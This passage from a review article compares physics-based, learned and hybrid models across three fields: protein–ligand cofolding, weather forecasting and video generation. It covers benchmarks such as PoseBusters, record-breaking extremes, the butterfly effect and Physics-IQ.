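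PoseBusters tests accuracy and physical plausibility separately. Its usual standard for accuracy is a root-mean-square distance of at most 2 ångströms between the predicted and true positions of the ligand's atoms. A carbon–carbon bond is only about 1.5 ångströms long, so a ligand can meet this standard and still have overlapping atoms or the wrong handedness. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold 3 meets the standard for 80.5% of ligands in the second version of the benchmark, or 93.2% if the user specifies the binding site. AutoDock Vina, a traditional docking program that uses explicit physics, is much less accurate on this test, reaching only about 60% even with the site specified.

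The error rate is far higher for some kinds of molecules. In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) examined 900 models of 15 sugar chains and found at least one error in 85.8% of AlphaFold 3's models. Most errors were in handedness, but 15.2% of the models had false double bonds and 3.9% had wrongly flat rings.

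Sugars are difficult partly because each has several chiral centres. If a model gets each centre right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 5% chance of an error on a ligand with one centre, but a 64% chance of at least one error on a chain of four sugars with 20 centres. Sugars are also rare in the training data, where about 5.7% of entries contain a protein bound to a carbohydrate.

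AlphaFold 3 made fewer errors when it modelled a sugar chain together with the protein that binds it. This is suspicious, since a sugar's handedness doesn't depend on what it is attached to. Luthfi and colleagues judged the errors by eye because no reliable automatic test for sugars exists, and they warn that PoseBusters may give wrong results for these molecules. Their sample of 15 chains is also too small to give a general error rate for sugars.

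### Altering the binding site

A model can produce a plausible structure without responding correctly to a change in the molecules. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests this by changing molecules in ways that should weaken or prevent binding. It covers AlphaFold 3 and three similar models: RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

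Masters and colleagues' main example was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the binding site help hold it in place. They changed all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they replaced them with glycine, which has almost no side chain. In another they used phenylalanine, which repels water and is bulky enough that it should fill the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with a very different one.

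They then checked what should happen using a physics simulation that drives the ligand in and out of the binding site many times, corrects for this extra push, and calculates the probability that the ligand is bound. They also added methyl groups to glucose, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds with its protein, and replaced ATP's negative charge with a positive one.

| Change | Probability of being bound | What the co-folding models predicted |
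|---|---|---|
| None (ATP in CDK2) | 61% | All four put ATP in its site |
| Site changed to glycine | 42% | All four kept ATP in essentially the same position |
| Site filled with phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept ATP fully inside, and the others stayed close to the site |
| Site changed to dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All four kept ATP in the original site |
| None (glucose in its own protein) | 91% | All four put glucose in its site |
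| One methyl group added to glucose | 81% | Chai-1 moved it out completely, and the others hardly changed |
| Glucose fully methylated | 0% | Boltz-1 kept it close to the site, and the others moved it out |
| ATP given a charge of +3 | 0% | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out, and the others hardly moved it |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because ATP is still bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so a model that leaves it there may be right. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response to the first methyl group as the expected one, but it is less impressive than they suggest, because the glucose is still bound 81% of the time in their own simulation. The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are the clearest failures, especially because several of those predictions contained overlapping atoms.

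To see whether the problem was widespread, Masters and colleagues made the same three kinds of change in 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with high confidence scores, 78% had the ligand in the right place before the changes. Afterwards, between 42% and 52% still did, depending on the change. AlphaFold 3 therefore moved some ligands, but it left more than half of those it had placed correctly where they were. The confidence score didn't reliably distinguish these cases.

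The models' inputs are part of the explanation. Most of them use the sequences and structures of related proteins as well as the protein's own sequence. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids probably won't change which relatives a database search returns, so most of the input would still describe a protein that binds ATP.

The test also requires models to indicate that a ligand does not bind, which these models cannot do directly. They always produce a structure that includes the ligand, and can signal uncertainty about binding only by placing the ligand elsewhere or lowering the confidence score. Their training data consist mainly of complexes in which the ligand binds. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* suggests that drug companies' data on molecules that fail to bind could help. It also finds that accuracy falls sharply for complexes unlike those in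 the training data.

However, simple memorisation does not explain all of the results. MEK1, a second protein in the study, was absent from the training data, yet three of the four models still kept its ligand in place after every change. Masters and colleagues also found no link between how many examples of a protein the training data contained and how well a model responded to the changes. But MEK1 belongs to the same family as CDK2, and its ligand binds in the pocket that normally holds ATP, so the models may have learned where such proteins usually bind ligands.

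Abramson and colleagues had reported a similar failure with unmodified molecules. Cereblon, a human protein, is open when nothing is attached and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases.

### Steering predictions with physics

One response to these results is to add physics during prediction. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* presents an open-source diffusion model with the same general design as AlphaFold 3. A later version, Boltz-1x, adds steering. Between the steps that remove noise, it calculates a penalty for physical violations and moves the atoms in the direction that reduces the penalty.

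For example, suppose two atoms should be at least 3 ångströms apart, and the penalty is (3 − d)² when their distance d is smaller. At a distance of 2 ångströms, the penalty falls at a rate of 2 units per ångström of extra separation. With a step size of 0.25, the software moves the atoms 0.5 ångströms further apart, to 2.5 ångströms, and the next correction brings them to 2.75. This kind of steering is a soft constraint because each correction halves the remaining violation but never removes it.

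A similar penalty can correct handedness. If a, b and c are the directions from a carbon atom to three of its neighbours, the product a·(b × c) is positive for one arrangement and negative for its mirror image. The software can penalise the wrong sign without retraining the model, because the ligand's description already specifies the correct handedness.

Luthfi and colleagues' results on sugars show both the benefit and the limits of steering. Only 22.6% of the structures Boltz-1x predicted had an error, against 85.8% for AlphaFold 3, and errors of handedness fell to 1%. But 22.1% of Boltz-1x's structures had badly shaped sugar units, against 0.9% for AlphaFold 3. Most of these errors were in sialic acid, which has a more complicated structure than most sugars. They warn that correcting one kind of error may create another. Their comparison can't confirm this, because Boltz-1x and AlphaFold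 3 are separate models. Running the same model with and without steering would show whether steering causes the new errors.

They also tested a way of giving AlphaFold 3 an explicit list of the bonds between sugars. In the 13 chains they could test, it removed every error of the kinds they counted. But it also deleted an oxygen atom from the end of every chain, so two sugars that differ only at that atom came out the same.

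Steering against overlaps and wrong handedness would not fix most of the failures that Masters and colleagues found. Replacing side chains with glycine leaves more space around ATP, so an overlap penalty has nothing to correct. In a pocket full of phenylalanine, the penalty might move ATP only a short distance. Whether a molecule binds depends on how its energy in the pocket compares with its energy elsewhere, which neither penalty measures.

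*Boltz-2* introduces a successor that predicts how tightly a ligand binds, and claims "a new standard in physical grounding". An independent evaluation, *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, compared it with a slower physics-based method on large sets of candidate drugs for two proteins. The two methods' binding strengths correlated only weakly to moderately across all the compounds, and not at all among the top 100. Some of that drop is expected, because binding strengths differ less among the top compounds. The physics-based energies are also calculated, so they can be wrong too. Still, drug researchers most need to rank the best candidates, and Boltz-2 couldn't reproduce the physics-based ranking of those candidates for these two proteins. The evaluation notes that Boltz-2 can also use steering to avoid implausible structures, but this takes more memory and time.

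*DeltaDiff* (2026) uses steering to make a model respond to mutations. Its penalty comes from a simplified energy function, which estimates how a mutation changes the interactions between amino acids. This estimated change pushes the prediction towards shapes that suit the mutant. In tests on three small proteins, steering produced shapes typical of the mutants more often than the unsteered model did, without any retraining. Each test changed only one amino acid, whereas Masters and colleagues changed 11 at once in CDK2.

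## Weather forecasting: physical, learned and hybrid models compared

Weather is one of the best fields for comparing physical, learned and hybrid models, because all three forecast the same days and stations around the world measure the actual weather a few days later. Predicted protein structures are harder to check, because someone has to determine the real structure by experiment.

### How each kind of model moves the weather forward

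A conventional model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure in each. At every time step it uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how these values change. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a cell, so programmers add approximate formulas, called parameterisations, for their average effect. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *MAUSAM* (2025) describes its two main products as they stood in 2022. HRES was a single ten-day forecast with cells 9 kilometres wide, and the ensemble was a set of 50 forecasts of up to 15 days with cells 18 kilometres wide. The members of the ensemble start from slightly different states, so their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

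A learned model replaces the equations with a network N that maps the present state x to a later one:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

Learned weather models feed each output back in as the next input until they reach the target day. Most of these networks train on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast passes messages between points on a mesh that covers the globe. GenCast is a diffusion model, so different starting noise gives a different forecast. ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), trained first on ERA5 and then on the centre's daily estimates of the current weather.

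NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that combines a physical solver with a neural network. According to *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), the solver computes large-scale air motion under gravity and the Earth's rotation, and the network supplies the effects of everything the solver can't resolve. The network processes each vertical column of air separately, using the same weights for every column. Running the network takes about 1.5 times as long as a step of the solver.

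The solver is differentiable, so training can adjust the network according to the error of the whole forecast. This helps because the solver and the network affect each other. For example, if the network adds slightly too much heat to rain clouds, the error may look harmless in a single step, but the extra heat can strengthen the winds, which bring in more moisture and cause more rain. Training over five days of hourly steps exposes the network to this feedback.

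In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran several of these models alongside ICON, a conventional German model. The last column of the table follows from the time steps.

| Model | What computes the next state | Width of a cell | Time step | Steps in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, finest version | Equations | 2.5 km | 4.5 seconds | 192,000 |
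| NeuralGCM | Equations and a network | About 80 km | 1 hour | 240 |
| GraphCast | Network | About 28 km | 6 hours | 40 |
| GenCast | Network | About 28 km | 12 hours | 20 |

A conventional model needs short time steps because its calculation becomes unstable if air or waves cross too many cells in one step. Halving the width of the cells therefore means halving the time step too, which increases the computation about eightfold.

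### Accuracy, cost and use

ECMWF has run AIFS operationally alongside the IFS since 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. A 51-member ensemble version followed in July 2025. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) states that AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes, using about a thousandth of the energy a conventional system needs. Training the network takes additional energy.

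Learned models still depend on physical ones. Forecasters can't measure every part of the atmosphere, so they estimate its current state by combining observations with a short forecast from a physical model. Most learned models start from this estimate, though some newer ones forecast directly from observations. The ERA5 dataset is produced in the same way, so even a network with no built-in physical equations learns partly from a physical model when it is trained on ERA5.

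### Blurred forecasts and the training objective

Early learned models produced forecasts that looked too smooth, in large part because training on squared error rewards averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. Predicting 20 for both towns gives a squared error of 100 at each. Picking one town for the storm gives an error at each town of zero half the time and 400 the other half, for an average of 200. Training therefore favours the first forecast, even though it contains no storm.

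Bonavita measured the smoothing in Pangu-Weather, a transformer from Huawei, in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023). The model's grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide, but its forecasts had too little energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 kilometres. The IFS, which Bonavita's employer ECMWF develops, kept its fine structure throughout the forecast. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals for Typhoon Doksuri, and the IFS predicted 957. The actual pressure was 944, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

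Averaging over possible outcomes doesn't explain all of the smoothing. In the first 24 hours, when the outcomes differ little, the average of the IFS ensemble still had nearly all the fine structure of ERA5, but Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it.

Bonavita also tested a physical relation between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, large-scale wind is close to geostrophic balance, in which the force from pressure differences cancels the effect of the Earth's rotation. The wind speed is then

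V = (g/f) × slope,

where g is gravity, f depends on latitude and the slope is that of a surface of constant pressure. At 45 degrees, f is about 0.0001 per second, so a surface that drops 60 metres over 600 kilometres gives a wind of about 10 metres per second. Real wind also has a smaller, unbalanced part, which is important for rising air and rain.

In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, both the balanced and unbalanced parts of the wind were too weak, the unbalanced part proportionally more so. If anything, the winds therefore followed the pressure pattern too closely. Bonavita calculated these results from only three days of forecasts. A case study of Storm Ciarán, *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023), also found that learned models predicted winds that were too weak, but could not attribute this to broken balance. A pressure pattern that was too flat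 was the more likely cause. Extra training constraints may help with balance. In *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025), a model trained to keep its variables consistent maintained geostrophic balance more steadily than a version without this constraint.

Changing the training objective addresses the blur more directly. Many newer models produce ensembles and are trained to minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the forecasts' average distance from the truth minus half their average distance from one another. If the wind in one of the two towns turns out to be 30, the single forecast of 20 scores 10. A pair of forecasts, 10 and 30, has an average distance of 10 from the truth and 10 from each other (counting each forecast's zero distance from itself), so it scores 5. A model therefore does best by predicting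 distinct, sharp possibilities.

This largely corrects the amount of fine structure, but not necessarily how it behaves. In the atmosphere, energy tends to move from smaller swirls to larger ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues found in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that GenCast, the AIFS ensemble and FourCastNet 3 had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not reproduce this transfer. In GenCast and AIFS, energy built up at small scales, possibly because both models generate their ensembles from noise that is unrelated from one place to the next. These results come from forecasts started on a single day.

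### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A network that forecasts ordinary weather well might still fail on weather more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) tested this systematically in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the record. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in many cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

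Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and another learned model, Fuxi, predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and every learned model predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES was more accurate than GraphCast, Fuxi and Pangu-Weather at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted too little heat, cold and wind, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble extrapolating, as if forecasts for each place had a soft cap near its most extreme training value. They found the same pattern in 2018 and in operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

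Another possible explanation is that all of these models issue a single forecast. A model trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is nearly always milder than the extreme that occurs, while HRES follows one possible course of the weather. Selecting only record-breaking days also favours any model that tends to forecast temperatures that are too high. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by selecting cases in which the forecasts, not the observations, broke the record. They also showed that HRES was better at separating record days from other days, even after allowing for a general shift in each model's forecasts, which is harder to explain by averaging alone.

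The most detailed reply came from academics independent of the developers. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ensembles with ensembles, so that every model had the same task. They tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google DeepMind model also called FGN, on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction that many forecasting centres apply before issuing a forecast. The first two columns show the reduction in error relative to the uncorrected IFS ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The last column shows how often a record was hotter than every ensemble member had predicted, for forecasts up to five days ahead.

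| Model | Error on all temperatures | Error in the probability of a heat record | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% |
| IFS ensemble, corrected | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% |
| IFS ensemble | Baseline | Baseline | 39–45% |

The learned models also gave more reliable probabilities. For every 100 heat records expected from the uncorrected IFS ensemble's probabilities, 148 occurred, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2.

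HRES and the IFS ensemble solve the same kind of equations, but on record days HRES was hotter than the ensemble's average more than 80% of the time and had a much smaller error. Extra physics can't explain this difference. A single forecast looks better than an average when the test includes only extremes, which may also explain much of the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured.

The reply covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't show that learned ensembles also beat the IFS on record cold or wind. It also doesn't settle whether networks can extrapolate, because a record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, and a model that also trained on years after 2017 may have seen hotter weather in the same place. The corrected IFS ensemble missed about as few records as the learned models, so part of their advantage probably comes from learning local corrections.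 Still, the result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that learned ensembles would have similar trouble with records.

### Cyclones stronger than those in the training data

Very strong tropical cyclones are a harder test because similar events are rare everywhere. Sun and colleagues (2025) examined whether learned models can predict cyclones unlike any they trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that FourCastNet, an early model, did substantially better on cyclones when its training data included such storms, which suggests that rarity is part of the problem. Models can still predict an event that is unprecedented in one place if something similar has happened elsewhere. For example, GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 well.

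Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer ensembles on 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots (33 metres per second). For the 41 storms in 2025 that they could score, they compared each ensemble's predicted storm positions with the actual ones. FGN was more accurate than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast was more accurate than the IFS ensemble for 78%. FGN was also the best at locating the strongest winds and lowest pressures within a storm.

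Both learned models still predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the IFS stayed closer to ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather. The training data are a more likely cause than averaging, which is unlikely because both models learn to produce samples of the possible outcomes, not their average. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and both models produced storms of roughly ERA5's strength even after further training on ECMWF's sharper operational data.

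The learned models reproduced an important physical relation, that stronger cyclones have lower central pressure. After Chalumeau and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall bias in wind and pressure, the two quantities varied together as they do in the operational data. FGN's training objective doesn't directly require this, because it scores each variable at each location separately. However, the test covers strong cyclones in general, not only those stronger than any in the training data.

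Rare behaviour can also be hard to predict in storms that aren't unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The paper did not test the newer ensembles.

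### The missing butterfly effect

Chaos theory predicts that tiny differences in the starting state eventually change the weather everywhere. In the atmosphere, the smallest differences also grow fastest, because they begin in storm clouds that change within hours. This faster growth cancels most of the benefit of reducing the starting errors and limits forecasts to about two weeks. If errors of every size instead doubled once a day, making the starting errors a thousand times smaller would extend a forecast by about ten days, and further reductions would extend it without limit.

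Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. In 2026 they repeated the test with Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty and measured how quickly the winds diverged. In the highest-resolution version of the physical model ICON, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. A lower-resolution version showed a prediction limit of 12 to 13 days.

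Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast error growth, which implies that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. The other models showed fast error growth when they ran on graphics processors, but it looked like random noise and did not follow the rain. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, this growth disappeared on an ordinary processor, so it came from rounding errors in the hardware.

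NeuralGCM's failure matters to the case for built-in physics because its solver contains the equations of air motion. Selz and Craig think the training data matter more than the design. The errors in ERA5's atmospheric states are about a thousand times as large as the differences in their test, so the data contain no clear example of how tiny errors grow. NeuralGCM's network learns to correct the solver towards the same data.

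In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) also blame the data, but for leaving out small, fast processes. They trained 12 identical networks on a simplified chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on only the slow variables did not reproduce the butterfly effect. They learned the average effect of the fast variables, but not the rapid error growth those variables cause. The networks trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced something close to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

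Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, showed a similar trade-off. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed rapid error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Part of that decline may occur simply because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often and adds its own error each time.

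Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict earlier weather from later weather, and its predictions had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past. An equation solver run backwards would quickly fail, because friction and mixing erase information it would have to recover. The network can predict backwards because its coarse data leave out much of the rapid, small-scale motion where errors would grow fastest.

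The missing butterfly effect is probably harmless for daily forecasting for now. Selz and Craig estimate that it dominates only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, and all the models in their test handled the slower growth of larger errors realistically. But a scientist using one of these models to study the limits of prediction could get the wrong answer, even though its forecasts are good.

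### What NeuralGCM gains, and long climate runs

NeuralGCM did better in the tests of energy transfer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it was the only one of the four models with learned parts that reproduced the expected movement of energy from small scales to large ones. But it had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres. At about 400 kilometres, the energy of the differences between its forecasts started at less than a tenth of what it should have been, and the forecasts did not spread apart as they should. This version's grid cells are about 155 kilometres wide, and its solver filters out fine detail to stay stable, so it may have too little resolution to do better.

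Its clearest practical success is in predicting rainfall. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) describes a version trained partly on satellite measurements, which predicted rainfall substantially better than ECMWF's ensemble despite having a lower resolution. Better data may explain much of this, since its training used observed rain as well as ERA5. Zhang and colleagues suggest hybrids as a remedy for the problem with record-breaking weather, but they did not test one. Neither did Wessel and colleagues or Chalumeau and colleagues, so these studies don't show whether a solver helps with record heat or extreme cyclones.

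Built-in physics could matter more for climate than for weather, because climate models run for decades and small errors have time to accumulate. Suppose a learned model with 6-hour steps adds one part in a million to the mass of the atmosphere at each step. The error is too small to notice in a ten-day forecast, which has only 40 steps, but over 40 years, or about 58,000 steps, the atmosphere would gain about 6% in mass. Software can prevent this by rescaling the total after every step, a simple form of the output correction described earlier. ACE2, a learned climate model, conserves the global totals of dry air and moisture in this way and runs stably over long periods. Its stability doesn't show how much the constraint contributes, because the totals can be correct even when the air and water are in the wrong places.

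An equation solver doesn't guarantee stability either. The rainfall version of NeuralGCM ran stably for decades, but its developers had trained several copies from different random starting points and kept the most stable one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise another problem. Climate models often train on data averaged over large areas or whole days, and simplified models trained with some variables missing have failed to predict how a system responds to an outside influence, such as extra greenhouse gas. A model could therefore warm by the wrong amount even if it conserved air and water exactly.

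## Do video models learn physics?

A video model receives only pixels, whereas the weather models in the previous section receive wind, temperature and pressure as numbers. Nothing in the video model's input identifies the objects in a scene or gives their mass. If the model still learned to predict how those objects move, that would be strong evidence that engineers don't need to build the physics in.

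OpenAI made a bold version of this claim in 2024 when it titled its technical report on the video generator Sora "Video Generation Models as World Simulators" (*A Survey*, 2025). In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) set out the arguments on both sides. Supporters say that a model can't predict the next frames of a falling cup without learning something about gravity, just as language models learn grammar by predicting words. Sceptics reply that a model can produce realistic footage by copying common patterns from its training videos. They add that a model that only watches can't tell causes from coincidences, whereas a child can push a toy and see what changes.

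Some early evidence supported the view that video models learn physics. *The Power of Next-Frame Prediction for Learning Physical Laws* (2024) reported that a simple readout could recover physical properties of six simulated systems from networks trained to predict the systems' next frames. A polished video made from a text prompt is harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple may fall in such a video only because the prompt described it falling.

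### Predicting pixels or predicting representations

A typical video generator starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a video into a smaller array of numbers and can rebuild the pixels from it. A diffusion network then generates such an array from a text prompt or some opening frames. The array must contain enough detail to rebuild the video, so the generator has to predict how everything looks, including things that don't affect the motion.

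Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed a different design in 2022, the joint-embedding predictor. One network, the encoder, turns video into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network sees only part of the video and predicts the representation of the hidden part. The loss is the distance between this prediction and the encoder's representation of the real frames. Both networks train together, so the encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details.

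Suppose a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day. A video generator has to draw every leaf, and the leaves may cover far more pixels than the ball. A joint-embedding predictor can drop the leaves from its representation and keep the ball. Its training method needs a safeguard, because the encoder could otherwise produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. The predictor also produces no pictures, so people can't simply watch what it predicts.

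### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

With a model trained on internet video, it is hard to know whether a test resembles something in the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training generators from scratch on simulated videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling in an arc. The models had 22 to 310 million parameters and trained on 30,000 to 3 million videos. In each test, a model received three frames, enough to work out the velocities, and generated the rest of the video.

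For the ball moving at constant speed, the largest model trained on the most data had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. The software that measured the balls itself had an error of 0.010, so the model was nearly perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Adding data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

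The correct rule for a ball moving at constant speed is very simple. Its next position is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so a ball that was at 3 centimetres and is now at 5 will next be at 7, and the same formula works at any speed. But training videos with a limited range of speeds also fit other rules. In one experiment, all the training balls moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4. "Keep the ball's speed" fits those videos, and so does "keep the ball's speed if it is between 2.5 and 4, and otherwise move it towards that range". Because of its inductive bias, the network learned something like the second rule, and slower balls sped up in the videos it generated.

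Kang and colleagues call this behaviour case-based, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example. When they added mirror-image videos, in which balls moved left, to the training data, some slow balls moving right suddenly reversed direction. In another experiment, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares and then showed it a blue ball. The model turned the ball into a square straight after the given frames, and turned red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 tests. Across all such pairings, the models gave colour priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

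Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes with four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and tested the model on ten it had never seen. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when training covered 6 combinations, but only 10% when it covered 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. The models also predicted collisions well when the training data included both faster and slower balls. They could fill gaps between training examples but not go beyond them. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about record-breaking weather.

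### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested commercial and research video generators on Physics-IQ, their benchmark of 66 real physical experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck blocking the chain. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles. A model receives up to three seconds of video and generates the next five. Software then compares where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos.

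One of the measures divides the area where both the real and generated videos show movement by the area where either does. If a real ball crosses 100 pixels, the generated ball crosses 100, and 50 of those pixels are the same, the result is 50/150, or 0.33. Two real takes of the same experiment average only 0.68, because small differences in the setup change what happens. The benchmark sets the agreement between two real takes as a score of 100.

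In January 2025, the best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 50% for guessing. Bad physics only partly explains Sora's low score. Sora also often cut to a different camera angle despite instructions not to, which the benchmark penalises heavily.

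*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong and that 30% of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. It corrected both problems, changed the scoring formula and used prompts written to suit each model. The table shows six models' scores from spring 2026.

| Model | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|
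| Grok Imagine | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Better-worded prompts raised Sora 2's score by 11 points, mostly because the camera moved less, so the benchmark still partly measures how well a model follows instructions. With the original prompts, Sora 2 had scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025, but its score later dropped. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not explain it. Anyone using such a model through a company's servers has no guarantee that it will behave the same way six months later.

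Rädsch and colleagues give 62.6 as the best score on the original benchmark, more than twice VideoPoet's. The system that achieved it used a joint-embedding predictor to guide a video generator. This score can't be compared directly with those in the table because the two versions of the benchmark use different formulas.

Other tests show which mistakes remain common. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when several laws apply in sequence, because the position and speed at the end of one event have to carry over to the next. They also do worse on real footage than on simulated scenes. In *Principia* (2026), one generated video of springs shows two blocks of different mass travelling similar distances, and another video contains a third ball that was not in the original scene. But one generator correctly made a solid cylinder roll faster than a hollow one.

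### Telling possible events from impossible ones

A model might know that a ball can't vanish even if it can't draw where the ball goes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested for this knowledge with a method from infant psychology. They showed models pairs of videos that differed in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side in one video, but never reappears in the other. They measured a model's "surprise" as its prediction error, and the model passed if the error was larger for the impossible video.

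V-JEPA, Meta's joint-embedding predictor for video, was trained only on ordinary footage. It picked the physically impossible video 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Two language models that accept video and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on about a week of video scored above chance. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, conclude that a system doesn't need hard-wired knowledge of objects to develop some intuitive physics.

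V-JEPA's knowledge was patchy. On GRASP, it was right 98% of the time about whether objects need support, against 58% for untrained networks, but it showed no significant gain over them on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. The test is also much easier than accurate prediction. A model that underestimated the ball's speed by 20% could still pass if its error was larger when the ball didn't come out at all.

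Most of this success disappeared on a harder benchmark. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic scenes, with moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87.2 | 57.5 |
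| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | Not reported | 96.4 |

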